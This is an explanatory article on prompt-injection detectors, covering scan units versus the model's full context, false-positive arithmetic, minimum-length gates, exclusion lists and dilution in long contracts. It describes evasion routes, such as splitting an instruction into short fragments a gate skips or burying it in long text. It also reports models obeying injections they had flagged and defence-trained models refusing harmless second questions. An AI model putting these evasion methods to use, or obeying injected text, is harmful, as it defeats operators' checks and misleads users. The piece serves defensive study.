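# Length limits in prompt-injection detectors, and instructions that reach a model in pieces

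## What does a prompt-injection detector see, and what does the model see?

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its operator or user did not give. In direct injection, the person using the system types the text in, usually to get around the operator's rules. In indirect injection, the text is in something the model reads while answering, such as a web page, an email or a file. The user may not know the text is there, so *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes them as a possible victim. Cloudflare's *How to prevent prompt injection* gives a harmless example in which someone added a line to a LinkedIn profile asking any language model that read it to include a flan recipe, and recruiters' emails then arrived with flan recipes in them.

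Indirect injection became a practical concern when products began giving their models text from outside. OpenAI notes in *Understanding prompt injections* that early systems were conversations between one person and one model, whereas a conversation today may include content from many sources. According to Microsoft (2025), the risk exists wherever an attacker controls any part of the model's input.

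Many operators run a detector, which is a classifier, rule set or language model that scores text for prompt injection before the main model acts on it. A detector is the easiest defence to add because it needs no change to the main model. It usually checks the text piece by piece, and many detectors skip some pieces to reduce false alarms. The main model reads all the pieces together, including any the detector skipped.

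### Why a model cannot reliably separate data from instructions

An application built on a language model usually starts from a prompt that its developer wrote, such as a request to summarise a passage, and attaches the passage to it. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) writes the prompt as *p*, the data as *d* and the joined string as *p*‖*d*. The model receives that string as tokens (words or pieces of words) and responds to all of it. Any command in *d* reaches the model in the same form as the developer's own. An agent has more sources, but *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) describes the same arrangement, in which trusted instructions, web pages, emails and tool outputs all go into one token sequence and the same layers of the model process them.

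A language model has no separate machinery for commands and for data. It predicts the next token from all the text so far. This is different from a database, where SQL injection can be prevented. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the data separate, so the database engine never interprets it as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that comparing the two problems misleads people. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

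Developers use role tags to label each stretch of a current model's input as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. The model is supposed to use text from tools as information without obeying it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how strongly a model's internal activations reflect these tags. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to tell which tag was present. Then they ran the probe over a conversation about gardening. The passages of model reasoning scored an average of 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as user text. Nearly all of the signal came from the passages' style. They found similar results for other roles and other models.

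*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in a model that maps instructions and data into one vector space with no enforced separation between them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly argues that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful but do not amount to a hard security boundary.

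A model that reads an injected instruction does not necessarily obey it. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, its model Claude Opus 5 followed no injection in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with the previous version. Training has made failures rare on such tests, but it does not guarantee that a model will resist every injection, so operators still put detectors in front of their models.

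### One request through an agent

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a calendar or a search engine, and read what they return. Suppose a user attaches a packing list and asks whether anything is missing for a trip to Lyon. The agent reads the list, looks up the dates in the user's calendar, fetches a weather forecast and replies.

Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, lists four places where an operator can attach a check: the user's input, the agent's pending tool call, the tool's response, and the final output. The Lyon request involves two tool calls and two responses, so a detector might run at seven points, counting the attached file. Prompt Shields, Foundry's injection detectors, look for direct attacks in the user's input and indirect ones in documents and tool responses.

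Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks in the company's coding agent. One detector scans each tool output before it enters the agent's context and adds a warning if the content looks suspicious. A second classifier judges risky actions just before they run. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool outputs so that text planted in them cannot influence the classifier.

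A detector's scan unit is the piece of text it scores in one call. The assembled context is all the text the main model has when it decides what to do. The table tracks both through the Lyon request, leaving out the tool calls.

| Text, in order of arrival | Scan unit | Assembled context |
|---|---|---|
| The user's question about the packing list | The question | Operator's instructions, question |
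| The attached list, which has no raincoat on it | The list | Operator's instructions, question, list |
| Calendar output: in Lyon from Thursday to Saturday | The calendar entry | Operator's instructions, question, list, calendar entry |
| Weather output: a week's forecast for Lyon, with rain on Friday | The forecast | Operator's instructions, question, list, calendar entry, forecast |
| The reply, which suggests a raincoat | The reply | Everything above; the model writes the reply from it |

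The middle column starts afresh in every row, while the right-hand column only grows.

### Three kinds of detector

The simplest detectors are pattern rules, usually regular expressions that match known phrases. They are fast and can run over text of any length. In the timings reported in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), a rule set took under a millisecond per item. But rewording a request can evade the rules, because they can't list every possible phrasing. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) concludes that a rule layer is essential for known templates but cannot replace a trained classifier.

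Small classifiers are language models trained on labelled examples to produce one number per text. Most have tens to hundreds of millions of parameters. They handle paraphrase better than rules do, though *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) notes that they raise many false alarms on innocent questions about prompt injection itself. In the timings above, two of them took 6 and 13 milliseconds per item when run in batches. On the test set in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Meta's smaller Prompt Guard 2 averaged 49 milliseconds. The set-ups differ too much for a ranking, but all of these times fall between a few milliseconds and a few tens of milliseconds.

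*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors with input limits from 512 to 2,048 tokens. The lower limit is less than 400 words of ordinary English. A text longer than a detector's limit must be cut off or split into windows, which are fixed-length stretches that the detector scores separately. For Prompt Guard, Liu followed the developer's advice and split long inputs into 512-token segments. Another detector used overlapping windows. In both cases, the text's score was the highest score among its windows.

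The third option is to ask a general-purpose language model. Liu gave two such models the user's request and one tool output, asked whether the output was trying to make the assistant do something the user had not requested, and used the probability of a "yes" as the score. A prompted model can read as much as its context allows, which today is usually enough for a whole web page or long document. But it is more expensive and slower than a small classifier. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported in *BrowseSafe++* that checking 1,000 web pages cost about $0.18 with a small classifier they had trained and $18.95 to $180.61 with leading commercial models, roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), a prompted Gemini model took about 38 times as long as a small classifier.

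### Scores, thresholds and errors

Classifiers and prompted models can both give a score, typically between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a decision threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of harmless scan units that the detector flags. Recall, which many papers call the true positive rate, is the share of real injections that it flags. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but also lowers recall. Jacob and colleagues tested Meta's first Prompt Guard at three thresholds. At the default of 0.5, it had a recall of 22.8% and a false positive rate of 2.9%. At 0.999, the figures fell to 17.0% and 1.8%. Getting the false positive rate down to about 1% required a threshold of 0.99988, where recall was 12.8%.

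A detector's recall means little without its false positive rate. On HTML pages, Chen and colleagues' small classifier and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used as a prompted detector, both caught 97% or 98% of the injections, going by the study's accuracy figures. But the classifier flagged 1.35% of the harmless pages, while GPT-6 Astra flagged 14.32%. A false positive rate per page also differs from a rate per 512-token window, because a page that fills ten windows gives the detector ten chances to raise a false alarm.

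It is hard to say in general whether small classifiers or prompted models catch more injections. The small classifier in *BrowseSafe++* was more accurate than all sixteen prompted models, but it had been trained on pages from the same collection as the test pages. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, a prompted model had a recall of 0.87, compared with 0.16 and 0.40 for two small classifiers. The best explanation is probably Liu's, that a detector works on inputs that look like its training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, the small classifier PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in a benchmark whose format it had been trained on, but 2.1% of those in simulated agent tool outputs.

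Recall also doesn't measure protection. The attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the injected goal is achieved, depends on the main model, which may recognise an injection in one setting and obey it in another. Chen and colleagues asked fifteen models to classify pages and, separately, to carry out tasks on the same pages. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page when asked only to classify it. For similar reasons, Gupta and Tembey insist that the presence of an injection and its success are distinct events.

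### Scoring the pieces, acting on the whole

Coverage is the share of the model's input that a detector scores. Say the Lyon question is 20 tokens long, the packing list 900, the calendar entry 80 and the forecast 1,000, for a total of 2,000 tokens, not counting the operator's instructions. A detector that reads only the first 512 tokens of each item scores 1,124 of them, so its coverage is 56%. If it instead splits long items into windows and scores every window, coverage rises to 100%. If it uses windows but skips items under 100 tokens, coverage is 95%, even though it never scores the question or the calendar entry.

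Full coverage still leaves a difference between the detector's view and the model's. Call the scan units *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, the detector's score *s* and the threshold *t*. In the common arrangement, the detector raises an alarm when

max(*s*(*u*₁), …, *s*(*u*ₙ)) ≥ *t*

while the model responds to *p*‖*u*₁‖…‖*u*ₙ, the operator's prompt and all the units joined. Each score depends on one unit alone. No term in the first expression depends on two units together, and a skipped unit contributes no term at all. The model's response can depend on any combination of them.

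The raincoat suggestion is an example of this. The forecast contains nothing about packing, the calendar contains nothing about rain, and the list covers neither. The suggestion follows only from all three together, and an agent that could not combine them would be of little use. The Lyon example does not show whether models will also combine fragments of an instruction when no single fragment states the whole instruction, which is a separate empirical question.

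Scoring text in isolation causes errors even when the text arrives in one piece. Liu found that PIGuard gave the maximum score, 1.00, to a tool output confirming a password change that the user had requested. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* includes a test built from 120 pairs, in which the same sentence is harmless in one context and malicious in the other. A classifier that ignores context gives the sentence the same label both times, which caps its results well below 100%. The first Prompt Guard did worst on this test, catching most of the malicious halves but also flagging most of the harmless ones. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) similarly criticizes filters that sit between an agent and the outside world, comparing their job to detecting a lie, "often without necessary context".

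Some detectors receive more context. Jacob and colleagues trained one that scores the prompt and the data as a single string, although their study excluded tool use and multi-turn conversations. Anthropic's action classifier covers a whole session but reads only the user's messages and the tool calls, so in the Lyon request it would not receive the calendar entry or the forecast.

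## Why do detectors skip short text and suppress alerts?

Most of the text that reaches a detector is harmless, so even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Many operators therefore use suppression rules, which skip some text or discard some alerts. One such rule is a minimum-length gate, which lets through text below a set length without scoring it.

### The arithmetic of rare injections

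Suppose a detector with 90% recall scores a million scan units, 100 of which contain injections. It catches 90 injections. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless units, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At 0.1%, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and one alarm in twelve is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

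If π is the share of units that contain an injection, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

When π is very small, the false positive rate *f* matters much more than recall *r*. In the example, raising recall from 90% to 100% would add ten true alarms, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.5% would remove 5,000 false ones.

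Jacob and colleagues designed their PromptShield detector around this problem. They doubted any model provider would want a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use. The problem is hardest for a provider that screens all its traffic, because much of that traffic is ordinary chat with almost no risk of injection. They trained PromptShield on 20,000 examples, tested it on about 24,000 from other datasets, and chose thresholds to reach four target false positive rates. The table applies their results to the million units above.

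| False positive rate | Recall of Meta's first Prompt Guard | Recall of PromptShield | PromptShield's true alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.8% | 94.8% | 95 | 10,000 |
| 0.5% | 12.4% | 87.8% | 88 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 9.4% | 65.3% | 65 | 1,000 |
| 0.05% | 1.5% | 47.5% | 48 | 500 |

Even for PromptShield, cutting false alarms by a factor of twenty halves the number of detections. The results are also somewhat optimistic because Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test data, whereas an operator has to choose a threshold in advance. The version tested here has 8 billion parameters. A version with 184 million, closer to the usual size of a small classifier, detected 43.2% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1% and 31.5% at 0.1%.

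False alarms also add up over a task. Liu replayed 97 harmless agent tasks and counted a task as stopped if the detector flagged any of its tool outputs. ProtectAI v2, a small classifier, flagged 30.1% of the outputs and would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. An older version flagged only 3.5% of the outputs but would have stopped 12.4% of the tasks. For long texts, *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false alarm in *N* windows as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the false-alarm rate per window. At a rate of 1%, a document that fills 402 windows has a 98% chance of at least one false alarm, if errors in different windows are independent.

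Not every detector has such rates. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model flagged none of the harmless tool outputs in either of Liu's two agent benchmarks. An operator with a detector like that has much less need for suppression rules.

### Why detectors flag harmless text

Many false alarms happen because a detector has learned what attacks usually look like, and some harmless text looks the same. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used only harmless input to test five detectors and two language models, Llama 3 and Mistral. The language models had been further trained with StruQ or SecAlign, which are methods of teaching a model to resist injections. The researchers reported biases involving the position of text, particular trigger words, and unfamiliar topics.

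The researchers tested for position bias by putting two unrelated exam questions into one prompt. On questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, the original Mistral model failed to answer 2.7% of the first questions and 2.3% of the second. After SecAlign training, it failed to answer 1.1% of the first and 89.6% of the second. After StruQ training, the figures were 2.4% and 62.2%. Attacks in the training data often come late in the prompt, so the models had probably learned to treat late text as a likely attack. Some of the failures may not be real refusals, since the researchers counted any reply without a recognisable answer as a refusal.

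The results for Llama 3 were similar but are harder to interpret, because its prompts had the second question in a separate input field. StruQ trains models to favour instruction fields over data fields, so ignoring that question may partly be the intended result of the training.

The evidence for topic bias is weaker. Average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks fell after the training, for example from 31.6% to 22.4% for Llama 3 with SecAlign. Li and colleagues attribute this to subjects missing from the training data, but they did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. Most of their averages also match those from the two-question test, so position bias could explain much of the fall.

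Only the trigger-word test included the detectors. It used 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words common in attacks, and then the same prompts without those words. The table gives the share of test prompts that each detector flagged, and the share it flagged among several thousand ordinary prompts.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts without them |
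|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns are the fairest comparison because they differ only in the trigger words. Those words account for most of the false alarms from Prompt Guard 2 and more than half of those from ProtectAI v2. Lakera Guard still flagged almost half of the prompts without the trigger words, so it was reacting mainly to something else.

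Newer models seem to do better on prompts of this kind. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Granite's false positive rate rose from 1.77% with one trigger word to 10.62% with three, while Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.54%. But these models screen for unsafe content in general, and a low false positive rate does not show that they would catch injections.

A detector can also do well on ordinary prose but badly on the records that agents read. In Liu's tests, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 66.9% of the tool outputs in a customer service simulation. Dingeto's *Detection Isn't the Hard Part* describes the same problem at StackOne, which connects AI agents to business software. An early version of its detector, Defender, flagged "Delete Test Field", a label that an administrator had written.

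### Why short text is hard to judge

That label is only three words long, is phrased as a command, and contains nothing to show that it is a label. A sentence or two of surrounding text would probably have made that clear. Dingeto's *Training a 22MB Prompt Injection Classifier* gives the example of a form field that asks people to select their highest level of education, which can also score high by itself.

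There is a statistical difficulty as well. A score that averages evidence over many tokens is steadier than one that averages over a few. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out the consequences for detectors of AI-written text, a different task that also uses a score and a threshold. Suppose a threshold gives a false positive rate of α on texts of *n*₀ tokens, and the average score of human text does not change with length. At length *n*, the rate is then

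α(*n*) = 1 − Φ(*z*√(*n*/*n*₀))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is the point that a share α of the distribution lies above. A threshold with a 1% false positive rate at 200 tokens has a rate of 5.0% at 100 tokens and 12.2% at 50.

Real detectors did not all behave this way. Janga and Zhan set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate at 200 tokens and applied them to passages of 10 tokens. A detector called Binoculars flagged 29.4% of the human-written passages, roughly as the theory predicts. Another, based on how probable each token is, flagged only 1.0%, because human text scored lower on average when it was short. But this detector had low recall on short text, catching 3.7% of AI-written passages at 10 tokens compared with 36.3% at 200 when each length had its own threshold.

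Detecting AI-written text is only loosely comparable to detecting prompt injection, because signs of AI authorship are faint and spread through a passage, while an injection can be a single plain command. A trained injection classifier also does more than average over tokens. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) found that most of the injection detectors in its tests rarely flagged harmless contract text at any length. So short text is a serious problem for only some detectors.

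Short text is very common in business data. A record from a personnel system may contain dozens of names, labels, dates and codes, and a detector that scores each field separately has dozens of chances to raise a false alarm. Skipping short fields reduces false alarms and computing time.

### Suppression rules in makers' documentation

Published documentation rarely describes a minimum length for the text a detector checks. One exception is *Jailbreak Protection*, from the documentation for NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to language-model applications. It describes a check for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. The check looks for gibberish at the beginning or end of a prompt by measuring perplexity, or how badly a language model predicts the text. It only examines strings of more than 20 words.

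Length can also be part of the score. Another NVIDIA heuristic divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high results, so the shorter of two equally predictable texts scores lower. At the default threshold, this heuristic caught 31.19% of the jailbreaks in NVIDIA's data with a false positive rate of 7.44%, which would mean about 74,000 false alarms in the million-unit example. According to *Injection Detection*, the ai-tool-guard library raises the score of very long text.

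The simplest way to suppress alerts is to raise the detector's threshold. F5's *Prompt Injection*, which documents a detector in the security company's AI gateway, gives a default threshold of 0.5 and uses 0.95 in its sample configuration. Mastra's *PromptInjectionDetector* and the documentation of LLM Gateway, a service that passes requests on to language models, recommend or describe higher thresholds as a way to avoid false positives, and OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* requires a minimum confidence before an alert counts. Thresholds can't be compared between detectors, because a score of 0.8 from one may correspond to 0.3 from another. A higher threshold lowers recall, but unlike skipping text, it still leaves the operator with a score for everything, which can be saved and reviewed after an incident.

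Exclusion lists name the text to ignore. *ctxsentry*, a scanner for code repositories, lets users exclude files, folders or individual rules, which is useful for security documentation because it often quotes attacks. Defender filters out identifiers, timestamps, version strings and similar fields before the classifier runs, and StackOne also lets users limit the classifier to fields they specify.

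Some detectors skip text because of where it came from. F5's detector skips system messages and the model's own earlier messages by default, and LLM Gateway's classifier does not receive system messages. A diagram from StackOne shows the outputs of internal tools going to the agent without a scan. Trusting a system message makes sense when the operator wrote it, but trusting an internal tool's output is less certain because it may contain text from outside the company, such as a customer's support ticket.

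After the classifier has run, Defender also lowers the score of a tool output in which few strings look suspicious, on the theory that a real injection raises several scores at once. In the version that StackOne's *The Leading Prompt Injection Defense* describes, blocking also requires a second score to indicate that the text is not an ordinary request to a person. Dingeto acknowledges that the classifier alone outperforms the full pipeline on the company's main benchmark and describes this as a tradeoff for fewer false alarms on business data, but does not say how large the difference is.

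An operator can also re-check a suspicious item instead of suppressing the alert. StackOne offers a mode that sends such items to a language model for review.

### How StackOne reduced false positives from 7% to 0.2%

StackOne has published one of the few before-and-after figures for a suppression rule. Dingeto reports that Defender's false positive rate on business data fell from about 7% to about 0.2%. Both rates come from the vendor's own benchmark of 940 tool outputs, taken from its connections to personnel, recruitment and customer-management systems.

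Most of the reduction came from retraining. StackOne added harmless text that resembled attacks, including business records, emails and error messages, to the training data, which lowered the rate to about 1.7%. The filter that removes identifiers and timestamps then lowered it to 0.2%. The filter also skipped about 45% of the fields and cut the average processing time from 83 to 45 milliseconds.

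On 940 outputs, 0.2% is about two false alarms, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. On a public collection of business-software responses that StackOne had not used for training, the rate was about 0.9%, and the filter made little difference. More importantly, Dingeto gives no recall figure with the filter on. The filter may cause almost no missed attacks, since a timestamp is unlikely to contain an instruction, but a benchmark of harmless data cannot measure missed attacks.

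StackOne's results suggest that an operator should try retraining the detector before having it skip text. Retraining accounted for 5.3 of the 6.8 percentage points without reducing coverage. But it takes effort and may not help with kinds of data missing from the training set. Dingeto argues for using both methods for these reasons.

### What a minimum-length gate costs

No published study appears to have measured how much recall a prompt-injection detector loses by skipping text below a minimum length. The loss can be estimated with a simple argument, but the numbers in it have to be assumed.

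If a share *q* of injections falls below the gate, and the detector would have caught short and long injections equally often, recall drops from *r* to

(1 − *q*)*r*

Suppose the detector in the million-unit example has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and that 40% of the harmless units are short and it flags 2% of those. A gate that skips short units then removes about 8,000 of the 10,000 false alarms. If 2% of the injections are short, recall falls from 90% to 88.2%, so the detector misses about two more of every 100 injections. With these numbers, most operators would accept the gate.

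Probably the best argument for a gate is that it loses even less if the detector is bad at judging short text. If the detector's recall on short injections is *r*ₛ, the gate loses only *q* × *r*ₛ, because the detector would have missed the rest anyway.

The difficulty is that *q* depends on which injections the operator counts. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of released detectors, the documents in the indirect-injection test had a median length of 19 tokens. A gate at 20 tokens would have skipped at least half of them. Another benchmark, or a month of an operator's own traffic, might contain almost none that short.

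An adversary can also influence *q* by choosing how long the text is. Past injections mostly came from people who had no reason to think about a gate, so a low *q* in past traffic is weak evidence of what someone who knows or guesses the rule will do. If *q* rises to 50%, recall in the example falls to 45%. The operator still sees 8,000 fewer false alarms, because harmless traffic stays the same. The missed injections produce no alerts, so the change would not show up in the detector's logs.

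This does not show that attackers have exploited such gates, or that they could do so easily. A very short string has little room for an instruction. But if the model combines fragments from several short strings, that limit does not protect it, because the gate would skip every one of them.

The same reasoning applies to exclusion lists and trusted sources, with *q* as the share of injections in the excluded text. An exclusion is safer when the content must pass a strict check. A field that exactly matches a timestamp format has no room for a sentence, whoever wrote it. Excluding a field based only on its name or source is safe only if nobody else can put text there.

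Operators who keep a minimum length could base it on measurements. Janga and Zhan derive the shortest text on which a detector can reach a chosen recall at a chosen false positive rate. This length is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the average scores of AI-written and human-written text, so halving the difference quadruples the length. By their estimate, the detector based on token probabilities would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of AI-written passages at a 5% false positive rate. A formula for injection detectors would need its own measurements, because their scores behave differently.

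Janga and Zhan's system also returns "insufficient evidence at this length" when recall would be too low. When they required a recall of 80%, it returned that result for all three detectors at every length up to 200 tokens. An injection detector could do the same, and the operator could count the unscored text or require approval before an agent takes a risky action based on it. With an ordinary gate, the rest of the system treats skipped text the same as text the detector scored as harmless.

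## How does the length of a text change a detector's verdict?

A detector may flag a sentence by itself but pass a longer document that contains it. It may also flag a harmless phrase but not the paragraph around it. Much of the direct evidence comes from *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, a study of legal contracts published in November 2026 by Mark Heimann, Katherine Taylor and Bruno Jacob of Ivo AI. The study tested eleven openly available detectors, none of which had a published false positive rate on contracts.

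### Eleven detectors on legal contracts

The researchers used two collections of contracts. The first contains 683 confidential contracts from a working contract-review service, mostly software subscriptions and master services agreements. The second is CUAD, a public collection of 510 contracts that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The median contract has about 6,300 tokens in the private set and 6,400 in the public one, but lengths vary widely. A tenth of the private contracts have 245 tokens or fewer, and the longest has 182,367.

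Heimann and colleagues split each contract into windows of about 512 tokens and counted the contract as flagged if the detector flagged any window. On the private contracts, the worst detector had a false positive rate of 92.39%. ProtectAI v2 flagged 60.61%, while its older version flagged 0.59%. Two detectors flagged every contract in the public set, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged none. Public contracts average 21.0 windows and private ones 14.7, and the extra windows alone make a false alarm on a public contract more likely.

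To measure detection, the researchers inserted fourteen short passages, one at a time, into 60 contracts. Nine instructed an AI reviewer to reach or suppress a conclusion, or restricted the evidence for it. Three, which the study calls unauthorised scope claims, made false claims about what the review needed to cover but gave no instruction. The other two were harmless controls: an ordinary clause about notices and a request that automated reviewers mention the contract's effective date.

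Each altered contract was compared with its own original, because a detector's score can depend far more on the contract than on the inserted text. For ProtectAI v2, the contract accounted for 97.6% of the variation in scores in one collection and 89.9% in the other. For five detectors in one collection and three in the other, the inserted text explained no more of the variation than chance would. A flag on an altered contract does not show that the detector found the inserted text if it would have flagged the original too.

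The controls address a different problem, that a detector may react to any insertion. The table shows six detectors' results for passages about confidentiality, one of two subjects the researchers tested. The third and fourth columns show how often an altered contract scored higher than its original, where chance would give 50%. Recall counts only contracts whose originals the detector had passed.

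| Detector | Originals flagged, out of 60 | Injection raised the score | Harmless control raised the score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 3 | 88.4% | 59.2% | 53.6% |
| Horizon-Labs | 23 | 79.3% | 61.3% | 71.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 1 | 79.0% | 62.9% | 21.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 49 | 76.5% | 34.2% | 21.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0 | 58.2% | 53.3% | 0.0% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0 | 56.0% | 50.0% | 9.4% |

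Horizon-Labs had the highest recall of the eleven, but it flagged more than a third of the original contracts. The larger Prompt Guard 2 rarely raised false alarms but missed most of the injections, and some of its apparent sensitivity was a reaction to added text of any kind. For comparison, the researchers wrote five simple pattern rules before looking at the contracts. The rules flagged 0.29% of the private contracts, and no detector had both fewer false alarms and higher recall.

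These results apply to contracts and may not carry over to other text. In Liu's tests on agent tool outputs, Horizon-Labs flagged 0.0% of the harmless outputs in one benchmark and 0.7% in the other, and it caught more injections than any other detector. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 caught about 61% of the injections in each benchmark at a false positive rate of 1%. Within the contract study, the ranking also changed with the subject of the passage. ProtectAI v2 did worse than chance on passages about service levels, where the injection raised its score only 36.9% of the time.

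### What happens as harmless text gets longer

Short and long contracts differ in more than length, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of length. Heimann and colleagues therefore chose 300 starting points in harmless text and scored the text from each one at 24 lengths, which gave 7,200 scores per detector. All the texts from a given starting point began with the same words.

Most of the detectors flagged almost nothing at any length, but the researchers found three patterns among the others.

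In one pattern, saturation, the share of passages flagged reached its highest level within 16 to 24 tokens, about the length of a sentence, and more text made little difference. A minimum-length gate on such a detector would remove false alarms only on labels and very short phrases. Passages longer than a sentence would still be flagged at the full rate.

Another pattern was a drop of 37.3 percentage points in the share of passages flagged between 64 and 96 tokens. Of the 300 passages, a net 112 changed from flagged to not flagged when the detector received about two dozen more words. This pattern fits the usual argument for skipping short text, since the detector makes more mistakes when it has less to read.

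Most of the fall must have a cause other than the one in Janga and Zhan's formula, in which a score becomes steadier as it averages over more tokens. Under that formula, the false positive rate is 1 − Φ(*x*) at 64 tokens and 1 − Φ(*x*√1.5) at 96 tokens, where *x* depends on the threshold. The difference between the two is at most about 5 percentage points, which occurs when *x* is about 0.9. One possible cause of the rest is that the detector's training data contained many short attacks and few short harmless texts, but the probe cannot confirm this.

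In the remaining pattern, the detector flagged harmless text at about the same rate regardless of length. Neither a gate nor longer scan units would help, because the detector is reacting to something other than length. Damage from converting PDFs to text, such as stray spaces inside words, explained only about 3% of the variation in scores. Formatting may matter more in other settings. When Liu removed the field names from structured tool outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%.

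Even where false alarms fall with length, a gate that skips short text could miss attacks. To avoid the high false-alarm rate at 64 tokens, the operator would have to skip text up to roughly 96 tokens, or about 70 words. For a later test, the researchers had a language model write new attack sentences of 15 to 45 words each. If such sentences arrived as separate fields, this gate would probably skip all of them.

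The probe used only harmless text, so it measured false alarms, not missed injections. Adding text to a passage changes its content as well as its length, although using 300 different starting points should average out most effects of particular words.

### Why a detector misses a sentence inside a document

A 30-token sentence takes up about 6% of a 512-token window. If a detector's score reflects the whole window, the harmless text in the other 94% can hide an injection, an effect called dilution. Heimann and colleagues tested for dilution by scoring the inserted passages both by themselves and inside contracts.

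Some detectors flagged a passage by itself but missed it inside a contract, in one case flagging it there only 2% of the time. Others missed the passage even by itself. The researchers call this second failure an absent representation, meaning the detector has not learned to distinguish such text from harmless text. The scope claims are the clearest example. Apart from the detectors that flag nearly everything, none gave a scope claim a score above 0.009, even with no contract around it.

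Scope claims are a somewhat unfair test, because they contain no instruction and the detectors were not trained to find them. But for any missed text, the operator should find out whether dilution caused the miss or the detector would miss the sentence even by itself, because the remedies are different. Smaller scan units can reduce dilution by making the injected sentence a larger share of each input. If the sentence scores near zero by itself, smaller units cannot help, and neither can a lower threshold, since much harmless text has a similar score. The operator then needs a detector with different training, or a different kind of detector.

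*Confidently Wrong* reports that one detector gave a set of injected instructions an average score of 0.523 by themselves and 0.070 inside documents, while another gave them almost zero in both cases. In a further test, ordinary harmless prose lowered the first detector's score but meaningless filler of the same length did not, so length by itself was not the cause.

That comparison covered only a few hundred characters of added text. *LongGuard* (2026) tested much longer inputs on fifteen models that screen for unsafe content in general, not specifically for prompt injection. One of them, WildGuard, caught 86.36% of the unsafe text at about 250 tokens, 13.73% at 4,000 and 0.09% at 32,000. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard declined much less, from 83.73% to 68.91%. *LongGuard* attributes some of the decline to the shrinking share of unsafe text and some to length itself. Length may therefore have its own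 effect in very long inputs even if it has none in a paragraph.

### No scan-unit length is safe by default

One way to counter dilution is to split the text into small segments. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on long documents such as papers, résumés and email threads. For most of the detectors, smaller segments meant fewer missed injections but many more false alarms. No detector balanced the two errors well at any segment size tested.

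Splitting a text into smaller pieces makes a false alarm more likely, partly because the detector checks more pieces. If each piece has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a 6,400-token contract has a 12% chance of at least one when split into 512-token pieces and a 63% chance when split into 64-token pieces. The rate per piece may also rise as the pieces get shorter. A detector whose false-alarm rate falls sharply between 64 and 96 tokens would raise many more false alarms on the 64-token pieces.

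Long scan units avoid these problems but make dilution worse, and they may be unlike anything in the detector's training data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did not work well on long ones. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results, so they changed how the probe combines evidence. One of their designs uses the strongest signals in the text instead of an average, so that a large amount of harmless text can't hide a small harmful part.

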